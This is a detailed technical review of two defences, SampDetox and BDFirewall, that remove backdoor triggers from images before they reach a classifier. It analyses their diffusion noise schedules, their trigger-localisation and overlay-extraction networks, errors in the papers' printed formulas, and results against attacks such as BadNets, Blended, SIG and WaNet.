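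For a clean image $x$ and its triggered copy $x'$, the visibility of the trigger is $v = (1 - \mathrm{SSIM}(x, x'))/2$, which is 0 if the trigger changes nothing. To measure robustness, Yang and colleagues mixed the triggered image with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$,

$$x_\eta = (1-\eta)\,x' + \eta\,\epsilon,$$

and looked for the noise share $\eta_r$ at which the backdoored model stops giving the attacker's label.

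They did this for ten attacks, with 200 CIFAR-10 images each. Triggers with $v$ below 0.13 had an $\eta_r$ below 0.18, and images with an $\eta_r$ of 0.18 or more had highly visible triggers. In their examples, a WaNet image had a $v$ of 0.005 and an $\eta_r$ of 0.072, while a SIG image had 0.197 and 0.432. Yang and colleagues present these as two observations, but with the same cut-offs, each implies the other. The pattern has small exceptions, such as an image with a $v$ of 0.102 and an $\eta_r$ of 0.182 among 30 further examples in the paper's appendix.

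The evidence is limited because the 2,000 pictures cover only ten kinds of trigger, which differ in much more than visibility. The robustness measure also mixes two effects. A noisy image can lose the attacker's label because the noise has broken the trigger, or because the classifier can no longer recognise the image. The second effect is probably large, since clean accuracy fell to between 48% and 59% when Yang and colleagues later ran their defence without any denoising.

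### The two stages

A defender cannot calculate $v$, since that requires the clean original. SampDetox, which never queries the classifier, therefore puts every image through both stages and compares the image with a cleaned version of itself.

The first stage adds 20 steps' worth of noise to the whole image, using the shortcut formula for diffusion, and then runs 20 denoising steps. This should break low-visibility triggers wherever they are. Denoising should also restore natural content closely but change a visible trigger, because the diffusion model has not learned to draw it.

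The second stage looks for that difference. It calculates SSIM between the input and the cleaned image in a window around each pixel, which gives a map of where the two disagree. Pixel $i$ of the cleaned image then gets

$$m_i = t_2\, d_i$$

steps of noise, where $d_i$ describes how much its window changed and $t_2$ is 120. A pixel with $d_i = 0.5$ gets 60 steps. Denoising counts down from step 120, and each pixel joins in once the count falls below its own $m_i$. The lightly damaged surroundings give the diffusion model something to go on as it redraws the rest.

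The printed algorithm sets $d_i$ to the SSIM score itself, which would put the strongest noise on the pixels that changed least. This is presumably a mistake, since Yang and colleagues write elsewhere that clean images receive only a little noise in the second stage.

### How much noise 20 and 120 steps add

The amount of noise depends on both the number of steps and the noise schedule, which sets how much noise each step adds. In the standard linear schedule from *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, $\beta_t$ rises evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps, with pixel values scaled from −1 to 1. The first 20 values of $\beta_t$ add up to about 0.0058, so $a_{20}$ is about 0.994. The noise then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-a_{20}} \approx 0.076$. After 120 steps, the standard deviation is 0.378.

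SampDetox uses a different schedule. Its appendix specifies 1,000 steps with the cosine schedule of Nichol and Dhariwal (2021), in *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, who found that the linear one destroyed information in small images faster than necessary. Their formula is

$$a_t = \frac{f(t)}{f(0)}, \qquad f(t) = \cos^2\!\left(\frac{t/T + 0.008}{1.008}\cdot\frac{\pi}{2}\right),$$

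with $T$ the total number of steps. This roughly halves the noise:

| Steps | Cosine schedule, −1 to 1 | On the 0–255 scale | Linear schedule, −1 to 1 | On the 0–255 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.042 | 5 | 0.076 | 10 |
| 120 | 0.198 | 25 | 0.378 | 48 |

BPP changes a colour value by at most 4 levels, which is about the size of the light noise, so the light noise can plausibly mask that trigger. The stripes in Barni and colleagues' traffic-sign tests had a strength of 20 levels, four times the light noise. A patch that turns a black pixel white changes it by 255 levels, ten times the strong noise. A person would still see a black-and-white checkerboard under the strong noise, so the second stage depends on the diffusion model to redraw the patch as something else.

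The premise experiment suggests the same. If it and SampDetox scaled pixels the same way, 20 steps would correspond to a noise share of about 0.04 and 120 steps to about 0.17. The first is below the 0.072 that the WaNet example withstood, and both are well below SIG's 0.432. Denoising would then have to help remove both triggers.

### What the theorems guarantee

Yang and colleagues give two theorems in support of the method. The first uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. Add $t$ steps of noise to a clean image and to its triggered copy, and the possible results form two Gaussian distributions with the same spread. The divergence between them is

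$$\mathrm{KL}_t = \frac{a_t}{2(1-a_t)}\,\lVert x - x' \rVert^2.$$

The divergence falls with every step because $a_t$ does. This holds for any trigger and any schedule, but it applies to the noisy images, not to the label the classifier gives after denoising. The divergence can also stay large. Under the cosine schedule, the factor in front of the squared distance falls from 286 after 20 steps to 12 after 120. Even then, if a single value changes from −1 to 1, the divergence is about 49, so the two distributions hardly overlap.

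*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), which introduced DiffPure, contains a theorem of the same form, yet DiffPure did little to stop BadNets in Shi and colleagues' tests. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) says it is unclear why diffusion helps even against adversarial perturbations, the small changes to an image that fool an ordinary classifier. It treats the link between lower divergence and greater robustness as a hypothesis to test.

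The second theorem is about finding the trigger. It states that restoration changes the trigger region more, in mean squared error per pixel, than it changes clean regions. The proof starts from the difference between a restored pixel and the original,

$$\hat x_0 - x_0 = \sqrt{\frac{1-a_t}{a_t}}\,(z - \hat z),$$

where $z$ is the noise that the defender added and $\hat z$ is the network's estimate. The region that changes more is therefore the one where the network misjudges the noise more. Yang and colleagues assume that this is the trigger region, provided that the network is well trained and its training data contained nothing like the trigger. That assumption is very close to the conclusion, and the theorem gives no minimum size for the difference. After 20 steps, misjudging the noise by a whole standard deviation moves a pixel by only about 5 levels out of 255.

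### Results and ablations

SampDetox averaged a CA of 88.6%, a PA of 84.2% and an ASR of 3.6% over the ten attacks on CIFAR-10. ZIP averaged 86.3%, 76.8% and 8.8% in the same tests, and CA without a defence was 90.9%. The next table shows what each stage contributed, with the most visible triggers first. Five of the attacks are new here. TrojanNN uses a picture of a white apple as its trigger, and LC (label-consistent) is a clean-label attack with the same checkerboard as BadNets. Dynamic generates a different trigger for each image, LF adds a smooth pattern, and ISSBA hides a string of text in the pixels.

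| Attack | Visibility $v$ | First stage only, PA / ASR | Both stages, PA / ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIG | 0.185 | 9.48 / 92.33 | 65.06 / 11.03 |
| TrojanNN | 0.137 | 35.51 / 46.86 | 89.95 / 1.86 |
| LC | 0.121 | 61.45 / 34.75 | 74.36 / 1.55 |
| Dynamic | 0.098 | 85.62 / 3.82 | 88.62 / 1.45 |
| Blended | 0.067 | 86.65 / 1.86 | 86.65 / 1.96 |
| BadNets | 0.052 | 88.15 / 6.61 | 90.15 / 2.11 |
| BPP | 0.009 | 84.84 / 6.15 | 84.83 / 6.15 |
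| ISSBA | 0.006 | 86.50 / 1.61 | 86.51 / 1.60 |
| WaNet | 0.005 | 88.91 / 5.60 | 88.92 / 5.59 |
| LF | 0.005 | 87.50 / 3.02 | 87.40 / 3.02 |

The four least visible triggers fit the premise well, since light noise accounts for all of the improvement and the second stage adds nothing. The first stage has almost no effect on SIG, leaving PA at 9.48%, about the same as with no defence. The second stage recovers most of the SIG images, but SIG remains SampDetox's weakest result, with a PA of 68.00% on GTSRB and 38.07% on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset where CA was 55.24%.

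Yang and colleagues chose the two step counts by trial. For the five attacks they call invisible, raising the light noise from 5 steps to 20 cut ASR from 27.58% to 1.73%, while going to 40 lowered CA from 90.65% to 82.30% with no further benefit. For the five they call visible, raising the strong noise from 40 steps to 120 cut ASR from 30.07% to 2.34%. At 250 steps, PA had dropped from 85.22% to 77.03%, but CA was still 92.39%. The paper has no error bars, and these figures are a better guide to trends than to levels. At the recommended setting, CA is 92.02%, higher than the 89.1% the same five attacks average with no defence in the main results.

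SampDetox needs no clean data if a suitable diffusion model already exists, but CA depends heavily on which model is used. On celebrity face photographs with a BadNets backdoor, CA was 94.38% without a defence and 90.27% with a diffusion model trained on other faces. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet's general photographs cut CA to 55.47%, and fine-tuning that model on faces raised it to 88.56%. A user with an unusual task would therefore need surrogate data.

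The method is also less effective against triggers that the diffusion model can generate. The CBA attack, for example, makes its trigger by joining two natural images. SampDetox cut its ASR from 90.17% to 37.28%, but PA reached only 38.45%.

The full process took 0.50 seconds per picture on an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card. Faster DDIM sampling reduced this to 0.07 seconds and left accuracy almost unchanged. The classifier alone took 0.04 seconds.

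### Whether a small patch breaks under light noise

Li and colleagues dispute the link between visibility and robustness. A 3-by-3-pixel BadNets patch covers less than 1% of a CIFAR-10 image, so it barely changes the overall SSIM, but they argue that removing it takes strong noise. They therefore classify triggers by what they do to the area they touch.

Yang and colleagues' figures partly support the objection. BadNets has a lower $v$ than Blended, even though they class BadNets as a visible attack and Blended as an invisible one. But SampDetox decides how much noise to add from a map that compares small windows, where even a tiny patch could stand out, rather than from the overall SSIM. The patch also did not need strong noise in their tests. Their BadNets example had an $\eta_r$ of 0.075, almost the same as WaNet's, and the first stage alone cut ASR to 6.61%.

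Li and colleagues got a very different result from the same step. After 20 steps of noise and denoising alone, BadNets still succeeded 95.03% of the time, exactly as often as with no defence. They used Yang and colleagues' diffusion model, the same classifier architecture and a patch of the same size. But the two teams trained their backdoored classifiers separately, and one classifier may have learned a more fragile version of the trigger. The low figure seems untypical of checkerboards, since 34.75% of LC attacks survived the first stage even in Yang and colleagues' tests. LC's average $v$ is below the 0.13 cut-off, so by Yang and colleagues' rule light noise should have been enough.

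The robustness experiment may have missed this because it added noise without removing it. A classifier might fail to recognise a checkerboard under noise but recognise it again once the diffusion model has denoised the image. The teams do agree about the two ends of the range, since in both papers light noise followed by denoising stopped nearly all WaNet and BPP attacks but hardly any SIG attacks.

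The objection also covers SampDetox's maps, which Li and colleagues examined for a range of attacks on CIFAR-10 and called "far from accurate". Most of the maps failed to pick out the trigger. For triggers spread over the whole image, they expected a nearly blank map, but only WaNet produced one. In their own runs, BadNets still had an ASR of 14.12% after SampDetox.

One possible reason for bad maps is that SSIM measures an error relative to the contrast in the window. Suppose restoration adds a random error of 5 levels everywhere. The score drops to 0.81 in a smooth piece of sky with a standard deviation of 5 levels, but stays at 0.999 in a window with a standard deviation of 100, such as one containing part of a checkerboard. The map would then flag the sky and miss the trigger. The checkerboard window would need an error of about 68 levels to score as low as the sky. The theorem about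 the trigger region doesn't rule out such a miss, since it concerns squared error and not SSIM.

Yang and colleagues' strongest evidence that the maps are accurate comes from TrojanNN, where the second stage raised PA from 35.51% to 89.95% with no loss of CA. Strong noise in the wrong places would be unlikely to do that. The stable CA is weaker evidence by itself, because a diffusion model can easily restore a smooth sky that the map has flagged by mistake. Yang and colleagues also print maps that appear to pick out the triggers, but these are single examples, like Li and colleagues' counterexamples. Neither team measured how well the maps overlapped with the triggers, although both had inserted the triggers themselves and knew where they were.

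## BDFirewall's three stages, from the most to the least visible trigger

SampDetox infers a trigger's location from what its diffusion model fails to restore, but Li and colleagues found the resulting maps unreliable. Their method, BDFirewall, published in August 2025, trains one network to find patches and another to extract faint overlays. It uses noise and a diffusion model only for the most delicate triggers. Every image goes through all three stages in the same order, so BDFirewall doesn't need to identify whether an image contains a trigger or which kind.

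### Visibility as the effect on the pixels a trigger touches

Yang and colleagues' visibility score depends on a trigger's size and contrast, while Li and colleagues' three classes depend only on what happens inside the area the trigger covers. The table shows how Li and colleagues sort the eleven attacks they tested, with the range of Yang and colleagues' average scores for each class.

| Class | What the trigger does | Attacks | Visibility $v$ over the whole image |
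|---|---|---|---|
| High-visibility | Replaces pixels | BadNets, InputAware, TrojanNN, LC | 0.052 to 0.137 |
| Semi-visibility | Mixes a pattern into the whole image | Blended, LF, SIG | 0.005 to 0.185 |
| Low-visibility | Alters pixels very slightly | ISSBA, BPP, WaNet, WaveAttack | 0.005 to 0.009 |

Yang and colleagues call the InputAware attack Dynamic. They did not score WaveAttack, which hides its trigger in an image's wavelet components, which separate coarse detail from fine. The semi-visible class covers almost the full range of scores. LF's smooth pattern scores 0.005, the same as WaNet's warp, but Li and colleagues group LF with Blended because its trigger is a pattern laid over the image.

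The new classes correspond roughly to how much a trigger can change a single pixel's value. A patch can change it by up to 255 levels, an overlay with a weight of 0.2 by up to 51, and BPP by about 4. WaNet only partly fits this pattern, because shifting a sharp edge by a fraction of a pixel can change the colours along it a lot. Li and colleagues set no numerical limits and classify triggers by how the attacker inserts them.

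Some triggers fall between the classes. A half-transparent logo in one corner, for example, only partly replaces the pixels under it and covers only part of the image. BDFirewall trains its patch finder on solid shapes and its overlay network on full-size patterns, so neither is trained on such a logo.

### Clean images but no queries

Because BDFirewall never queries the model, the defender gets no feedback, such as the changes in prediction that help BDMAE find tiny triggers.

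The defender instead needs surrogate data to train the networks. Li and colleagues add made-up triggers to clean images and train each network to undo the changes. They know where each trigger is and what it covered, so they have the correct answer for every training image. They say the surrogate data should have the same classes as the supplier's training data, but none of their training losses uses class labels, so unlabelled images from those classes should be enough.

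It is less clear how closely the pictures must match the task. The main CIFAR-10 experiments used CIFAR-10 itself as the surrogate data, which is about the closest match a defender could have.

Yu and colleagues left BDFirewall out of their tests, citing its calibration of detection thresholds, but Li and colleagues' paper doesn't describe any such calibration. The method uses clean images to train its networks, so a user who has none still can't use it.

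### Stage I: finding a patch and painting over it

Stage I uses a locator network to mark the patch and an inpainter network to fill in the marked area. Both are U-Nets, which compress an image into a small summary and then expand it again, with shortcuts that carry fine detail past the compression.

To train the locator, Li and colleagues paste random triangles, squares and circles, filled with solid colours, mosaics or noise, onto clean images. The position, shape and pattern change throughout training, so the locator has to learn what foreign objects look like in general instead of memorising one trigger.

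The locator marks the clean area rather than the trigger. Li and colleagues reason that triggers vary without limit, while neighbouring pixels in a natural image usually belong together. Let $c_i$ be 1 if pixel $i$ is clean and 0 if it belongs to the patch, and let $\hat c_i$ be the locator's estimate, between 0 and 1. The main training loss is the cross-entropy

$$L_{\text{CE}} = -\sum_i \big[\, c_i \log \hat c_i + (1-c_i)\log(1-\hat c_i)\,\big],$$

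which is large when the locator is confidently wrong. The paper prints this formula without the square brackets. Read literally, the minus sign would then apply only to the first term, and training would reward the locator for calling patch pixels clean.

A patch usually covers far less of the image than the clean area does, and a locator could score well on most pixels by calling everything clean. Li and colleagues therefore add a second loss, the Dice loss, which measures how well two areas overlap:

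$$L_{\text{Dice}} = 1 - \frac{2\sum_i c_i \hat c_i}{\sum_i c_i + \sum_i \hat c_i}.$$

The total is a weighted sum of the two, with weights that the paper does not give.

As printed, the Dice loss does little to correct the imbalance, because it measures the overlap of the large clean area. Suppose a 32-by-32 picture has a 3-by-3 patch and the locator labels all 1,024 pixels clean. The overlap is still almost perfect, so the loss is only 0.004. If the loss measured the overlap of the patch instead, it would be 1. Cross-entropy handles this mistake much better. If the locator gives every pixel a 99% chance of being clean, the nine patch pixels add about 41 to the loss and the 1,015 clean ones add about 10. Swapping the two labels doesn't change cross-entropy, so marking the clean area instead of the trigger weakens only the Dice loss.

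#### Correcting an incomplete mask

Li and colleagues noticed that the masks were often incomplete, especially at the edges of the patch. To improve them, they borrowed a module from research on removing watermarks from photographs. Liang, Niu and colleagues (2021), in *Visible Watermark Removal via Self-calibrated Localization and Background Refinement*, had a similar problem, since one general detector could not cope with watermarks of every shape, colour and transparency. Their module adjusts the detector to each image:

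1. It makes a rough mask of the watermark.
2. It averages the network's internal features over the masked area, which gives a rough description of this particular watermark.
3. It compares the features at every pixel with that average.
4. It marks the pixels that are similar, which adds parts that the rough mask missed and drops false alarms.

This works because most pixels in the rough mask belong to the watermark, so their average describes it fairly well. In BDFirewall, the average is meant to describe the clean area, which may include a dog, a lawn and a strip of sky. An average over such different things is a less precise reference than an average over one watermark, so the module may help less.

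Even with this correction, incomplete masks may remain a problem. *Blind Visible Watermark Removal with Morphological Dilation* (2025) reports that the masks of current watermark removers, including Liang and colleagues' method, are often smaller than the watermark and leave part of it behind. The paper's method dilates the mask, growing it outwards by a few pixels, before repainting. BDFirewall has no such margin. Adding one would be easy, but it would mean repainting a few more clean pixels around anything the locator marks.

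#### Filling the hole

The inpainter receives the three colour channels of the image and a fourth channel that marks the hole. Its training loss is the average error inside the hole,

$$L_{\text{fill}} = \frac{\sum_i (1-c_i)\,\lvert r_i - x_i\rvert}{\sum_i (1-c_i) + \epsilon},$$

where $r$ is the repainted image, $x$ is the original before the patch was added, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Errors elsewhere don't count, because BDFirewall uses the repainted image only where the locator has found something:

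$$x' = \hat c \odot x + (1-\hat c)\odot r.$$

Here $x$ is the suspicious input. If the locator finds no trigger, $\hat c$ is 1 everywhere and the image passes through unchanged. Stage I can therefore be almost harmless to clean images if it raises few false alarms.

If the locator is unsure and $\hat c$ is 0.1 at a patch pixel, the formula leaves a tenth of the patch's colour there, up to 25 levels. Rounding the mask to 0 or 1 would avoid this. Li and colleagues call the mask binary in an appendix, but their formulas don't include a rounding step.

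### Stage II: extracting a faint overlay

A blended pattern leaves no clean region to compare with, so Stage II has to separate two overlaid images. This has no unique solution from a single image, because a pale pink haze, for example, could be either a trigger or evening light.

Li and colleagues rely on clean images being more predictable than triggers. An ordinary denoising network learns to separate noise from a picture. They instead treat the picture as the noise and the faint trigger as the signal, which they call "de-cleaning". The de-cleaning network, $S$, is another U-Net that should return the trigger overlay if there is one and a black image if there isn't.

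For practice, they generate overlays as large as the image, made of coloured shapes on random backgrounds, and blend each overlay $\Delta$ into a clean image $x$ with the formula of the Blended attack. The result is a practice image $x_w$, in which the overlay has a random weight $w$ between 0.1 and 0.4. The standard Hello Kitty attack, with a weight of 0.2, is well inside this range. Two losses then set the network's task:

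$$L_{\text{overlay}} = \lVert \Delta - S(x_w)\rVert_2, \qquad L_{\text{clean}} = \lVert S(x)\rVert_2.$$

In use, BDFirewall subtracts the network's output from the image that Stage I produced:

$$x'' = x' - S(x').$$

#### What the network has to return

These equations are inconsistent. The target in the training loss is the full-strength overlay, $\Delta$, but the image contains only $w\Delta$, so subtracting the full overlay removes far too much. The table shows this for two pixels, with $w = 0.2$ and values from 0 to 255.

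| | Light pixel, dark overlay | Dark pixel, light overlay |
|---|---|---|
| Clean value | 200 | 20 |
| Overlay value | 50 | 250 |
| After blending | 170 | 66 |
| Minus the full overlay | 120 | −184 |
| Minus 0.2 times the overlay | 160 | 16 |
| The same, divided by 0.8 | 200 | 20 |

Subtracting the full overlay would replace a faint Hello Kitty with a strong negative of it. The stage works only if the network returns the overlay at its blended strength, and it probably does. Li and colleagues show examples of the network's output alongside copies magnified three times to make the patterns easier to see, which full-strength overlays would not need. Most likely, the training target was $w\Delta$ and the printed loss leaves out the $w$.

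A target of $w\Delta$ also makes the two losses consistent. A clean image is then the case where $w$ is zero, and the correct output fades to black as the overlay gets fainter. With the printed target, an image with a 10% overlay should produce a full-strength pattern, while an almost identical clean image should produce nothing.

Even then, the subtraction doesn't fully restore the image. The last row of the table shows the missing step, a division by $1-w$. The full formula is in Liu, Zhu and Bai (2020), in *WDNet*, a watermark remover that Li and colleagues cite:

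$$x = \frac{x_w - w\,\Delta}{1-w}.$$

WDNet can divide by $1-w$ because its network estimates the opacity $w$ as well as the watermark. BDFirewall doesn't estimate $w$, so its output stays darker by a factor of $1-w$. With the Hello Kitty attack, every pixel ends up at 80% of its original brightness. Li and colleagues could have avoided this by training their network to return the whole change that blending makes, $w(\Delta - x)$, because subtracting that from the blended image restores the clean image exactly.

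SIG causes a different problem because it adds a wave to the image instead of blending one in. The wave lowers pixel values as often as it raises them. The training overlays are ordinary pictures with no values below zero, so the network was never trained to return a negative pattern. It could still remove the stripes by returning a wave shifted upwards, but this would darken the whole image. That would fit Li and colleagues' comment that removing a wave of strength 40 loses about 80 levels out of 255.

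WDNet provides some support for the general approach. Liu and colleagues compared a network that produced the clean image directly with one that estimated the watermark and then reversed the blending. On coloured watermarks, the root-mean-square error in the watermarked area was 25.42 for the direct network and 19.05 for the one that reversed the blending. Adding a small clean-up network further reduced the error to 17.49. These watermarks had opacities between 0.3 and 0.7 and were easier to see than most of BDFirewall's overlays.

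#### The contrastive loss

Li and colleagues found that the two losses alone still led the network to confuse clean and blended images, and it removed some overlays only partly. They therefore added a third loss, which compares features from the middle of the network. The features of a blended image should be closer to those of its overlay than to those of the clean picture. With $h$ for these features and $\tau$ for a constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences, the usual form of such a loss is

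$$L_{\text{con}} = -\log \frac{\exp\big(h(x_w)\cdot h(\Delta)/\tau\big)}{\exp\big(h(x_w)\cdot h(\Delta)/\tau\big) + \exp\big(h(x_w)\cdot h(x)/\tau\big)}.$$

The paper prints only the fraction, without the minus sign and the logarithm, which would reverse the loss's effect. Suppose the blended image scores 2 for similarity to the overlay and 0 for similarity to the clean picture, which is the desired result. The fraction is then 0.88, but it drops to 0.12 if the scores are swapped. Because training minimizes the loss, the printed version would push the network towards the swapped scores. With the minus sign and the logarithm, the loss is 0.13 for the desired result and 2.13 for the swapped scores.

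The printed formula also compares the features of the blended image with the overlay and the clean picture themselves, although the text says it uses the intermediate features of all three. Both slips are probably errors in the write-up, not the method, since Stage II removed most overlays in the experiments. Li and colleagues promised to release their code once the paper was accepted, and the code would settle the matter.

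### Stage III and the complete algorithm

The last stage repeats SampDetox's first stage, with the same 20 steps of noise and denoising. It uses the same diffusion model for CIFAR-10, but Li and colleagues trained new models for the other datasets with Yang and colleagues' code. Li and colleagues call this stage "single-step" diffusion in their introduction, but they use 20 steps in the method section and the algorithm.

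With $F$ for the locator and $R$ for the inpainter, the complete procedure for an input $x$ is:

1. Find the clean area: $\hat c = F(x)$.
2. Repaint the rest: $r = R(x,\, 1-\hat c)$.
3. Combine the two: $x' = \hat c\odot x + (1-\hat c)\odot r$.
4. Estimate the overlay: $o = S(x')$.
5. Subtract it: $x'' = x' - o$.
6. Add 20 steps' worth of noise to $x''$, which gives $x_{20}$.
7. For $t = 20, 19, \dots, 1$, take one denoising step from $x_t$ to $x_{t-1}$.
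8. Send $x_0$ to the classifier.

The denoising step is the same as ZIP's, but without the steering. The fresh noise that it adds has the variance

$$\sigma_t^2 = \frac{1-a_{t-1}}{1-a_t}\,\beta_t,$$

which is zero at the last step because $a_0 = 1$. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* also tried the simpler choice $\sigma_t^2 = \beta_t$ and found that it worked about equally well.

This version corrects two slips in the printed algorithm. Its step 2 gives the inpainter the clean area instead of the hole, which contradicts the formula in the text. It also returns $x_1$ instead of $x_0$ at the end, though this would hardly matter because the noise left in $x_1$ is less than one level out of 255.

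The three networks in the first two stages have only a handful of layers each, and an image passes through each network once. The diffusion model runs 20 times and accounts for most of the computing time. SampDetox needs up to 140 denoising steps because it also removes patches by diffusion.

### A patched picture and a blended picture

Suppose a 32-by-32 photograph of a frog has BadNets' 3-by-3 checkerboard in the corner. If the locator works, it marks the patch's nine pixels, and the inpainter fills them with something like the surrounding grass, leaving the other 1,015 pixels unchanged. The de-cleaning network should then return a black image, since there is no overlay. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, its output is never perfectly black, and subtracting it alters the picture slightly. Finally, light noise and denoising soften some of the fine detail before the image, now without the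 checkerboard, goes to the classifier.

If the locator misses the patch, the later stages offer little protection. The de-cleaning network is trained to detect faint patterns across the whole image, and noise of 5 levels barely changes a checkerboard with a contrast of 255. With Stage I switched off, BadNets still worked almost every time.

Some gaps in the mask are harmless, though. Li and colleagues show a picture in which the locator marked only the white squares of an LC checkerboard on a black background. The black squares matched the background, so replacing them would have changed nothing.

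When a faint Hello Kitty covers the whole image of the same frog, no area looks more foreign than the rest. The locator should then mark everything as clean and leave the picture alone, as it does in Li and colleagues' printed example. The de-cleaning network then has to recover the Hello Kitty.

A pixel with a clean value of 100 under a white part of the cat rises to 131 after blending, with 80 from the frog and 51 from the cat. If the network recovers the overlay perfectly at its blended strength, subtracting it leaves 80. If the network recovers only four fifths of the overlay, about 10 levels of the cat remain. That is similar in size to the light noise in Stage III, so this last stage has a fair chance of disrupting the remainder. In the experiments, Stage III stopped many of the Blended attacks that survived the subtraction.

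Stage III probably does not restore the lost brightness, because the diffusion model can leave a photograph of a frog slightly dark and still produce a natural image. This may be one reason BDFirewall recovers the correct label less often for Blended and SIG than for patches. Li and colleagues give two others: these triggers damage the picture underneath, and reconstructing them is never exact.

### The argument for the order

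Li and colleagues argue that each stage must come before any treatment that would destroy the evidence it relies on. The locator finds a patch by its abrupt break with the surrounding pixels. Subtracting an overlay or running a diffusion model changes the entire image and can soften that break, so BDFirewall has to remove patches first. It removes overlays second because the de-cleaning network needs the overlay and the picture to be as separable as possible, and noise and denoising would mix them further. Low-visibility triggers can be left until last because light noise should still disrupt them after the other two stages.

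The argument for going from the most to the least visible trigger depends on side effects, and only indirectly on visibility. Stage I changes only the pixels it marks, Stage II changes every pixel a little, and Stage III redraws fine detail everywhere. The order works because the most visible triggers in this scheme are also the most local, so they can be repaired without changing the rest of the image.

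There is a stronger reason to put noise last than to put patches before overlays. If the overlay stage ran first, subtracting a faint, smooth pattern from a checkerboard patch would leave its sharp edges almost intact, and the locator should still find them. The diffusion model in the noise stage, however, may redraw those edges. The experimental results are consistent with this, as moving the noise stage forward did much more harm than swapping the other two.

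SampDetox adds its light noise first but avoids part of the problem by keeping the original image for comparison. BDFirewall passes only the latest version of the image to the next stage. It could instead run the locator and the de-cleaning network on the original input, save the mask and the overlay, and apply them later, an option Li and colleagues do not discuss. The argument therefore shows that these networks should run before noise is added, but not that the triggers must be removed in that order.

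The best order also depends on how the networks were trained. The locator was trained only on sharp patches in otherwise unaltered images, so it may well do badly on an image that a diffusion model has already smoothed. A locator trained on smoothed images might find patches that this one misses.

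## What BDFirewall's experiments show about the stages and their order

Li and colleagues tested BDFirewall against all eleven attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine of them on Imagenette and CIFAR-100, which has images the same size as CIFAR-10's but 100 classes. In nearly all the attacks, the attacker had poisoned 10% of the training images, and none of the attackers knew about the defence. The classifier was a PreActResNet-18, a medium-sized image network. For comparison, the team ran ZIP and SampDetox on the same backdoored models.

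### Results on the three datasets

Without a defence, every attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded at least 89% of the time. The table compares BDFirewall's results with SampDetox's, in per cent.

| Attack | CA, no defence | CA | PA | ASR | SampDetox, PA / ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.33 | 87.13 | 84.73 | 2.38 | 71.90 / 14.12 |
| InputAware | 90.67 | 86.51 | 82.83 | 3.47 | 48.57 / 49.49 |
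| TrojanNN | 93.44 | 88.77 | 84.72 | 2.25 | 22.95 / 72.95 |
| LC | 91.79 | 87.63 | 87.28 | 1.42 | 13.10 / 86.50 |
| Blended | 93.47 | 88.52 | 74.69 | 4.01 | 38.10 / 54.34 |
| LF | 93.19 | 88.27 | 79.26 | 4.41 | 48.76 / 44.16 |
| SIG | 90.13 | 87.78 | 74.71 | 1.95 | 3.13 / 95.31 |
| ISSBA | 93.81 | 91.87 | 90.72 | 0.93 | 89.40 / 0.92 |
| BPP | 90.69 | 87.82 | 82.77 | 1.27 | 81.09 / 1.76 |
| WaNet | 91.24 | 85.59 | 84.44 | 2.77 | 83.85 / 2.47 |
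| WaveAttack | 92.33 | 84.57 | 80.69 | 2.76 | 72.91 / 2.69 |
| Average | 92.01 | 87.68 | 82.44 | 2.51 | 52.16 / 38.61 |

BDFirewall lowers clean accuracy by about four points and stops nearly every attack. ZIP did worse than SampDetox, with an average PA of 35.2% and an ASR of 47.0%. Almost all of BDFirewall's lead over SampDetox comes from patch and overlay attacks. SampDetox does nearly as well against the four low-visibility attacks at the bottom of the table, as expected, because BDFirewall's last stage is the same as SampDetox's first stage.

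The size of BDFirewall's lead over SampDetox is doubtful. On the ten attacks that both teams tested, Li and colleagues measured an average PA of 50.1% and an ASR of 42.2% for SampDetox, whereas Yang and colleagues, who developed it, reported 84.2% and 3.6%. BDFirewall's average PA on the same ten attacks was 82.6%, slightly below the PA that Yang and colleagues reported for SampDetox.

The two teams' results most likely differ because they trained their classifiers separately, as with their conflicting results for light noise on BadNets. A third team, Yu and colleagues, found that SampDetox stopped nearly all attacks on CIFAR-10, but on Imagenette a blended noise pattern still had an ASR of 97.71%. SampDetox's effectiveness seems to vary a lot from one trained model to another, and nobody outside Li and colleagues' team has published similar tests of BDFirewall.

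Clean accuracy (CA) fell by an average of 8.3 points on CIFAR-100 but only 1.4 on Imagenette. Imagenette's images were 160 pixels wide, so a small alteration destroys less of what identifies the object. CIFAR-100 has tiny images and many similar classes. PA on CIFAR-100 averaged 50.8%, compared with a CA of 58.2%, and was only 38.59% for the SIG attack.

Li and colleagues also tested seven of the attacks on three other architectures. BDFirewall cleans images the same way for every network, so the test shows how well different networks handle what remains after cleaning. Across all four architectures, CA fell by 3.77 points on average, and ASR never exceeded 6.89%.

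Blended and SIG were the hardest attacks for every network, with PAs between 69% and 76%. The strongest classifier, a vision transformer, scored 96.40% on clean images without a defence but only 75.42% on cleaned Blended images. PreActResNet-18 scored three points lower on clean images but did almost as well on the cleaned ones. This suggests that the quality of the cleaned images limits accuracy, and that a better classifier would not recover much more.

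### What each stage contributes

BDFirewall repaints patches in Stage I, subtracts overlays in Stage II, and adds and removes light noise in Stage III. Li and colleagues tested every combination of stages to see what each one does. The table gives PA and then ASR on CIFAR-10.

| Stages in use | BadNets | Blended | SIG | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 90.67 / 0.92 | 0.53 / 99.43 | 0.07 / 99.92 | 9.77 / 89.68 |
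| II | 5.08 / 94.91 | 70.21 / 26.14 | 71.84 / 14.94 | 35.87 / 59.73 |
| III | 4.95 / 95.03 | 39.35 / 53.14 | 1.00 / 98.88 | 84.54 / 1.35 |
| I and II | 87.04 / 1.74 | 70.20 / 26.15 | 71.80 / 14.94 | 13.03 / 86.23 |
| I and III | 86.67 / 2.77 | 39.58 / 52.70 | 0.98 / 98.88 | 85.21 / 1.62 |
| II and III | 6.24 / 92.98 | 74.43 / 4.03 | 74.53 / 2.71 | 84.80 / 2.56 |
| All three | 84.73 / 2.38 | 74.69 / 4.01 | 74.71 / 1.95 | 84.44 / 2.77 |

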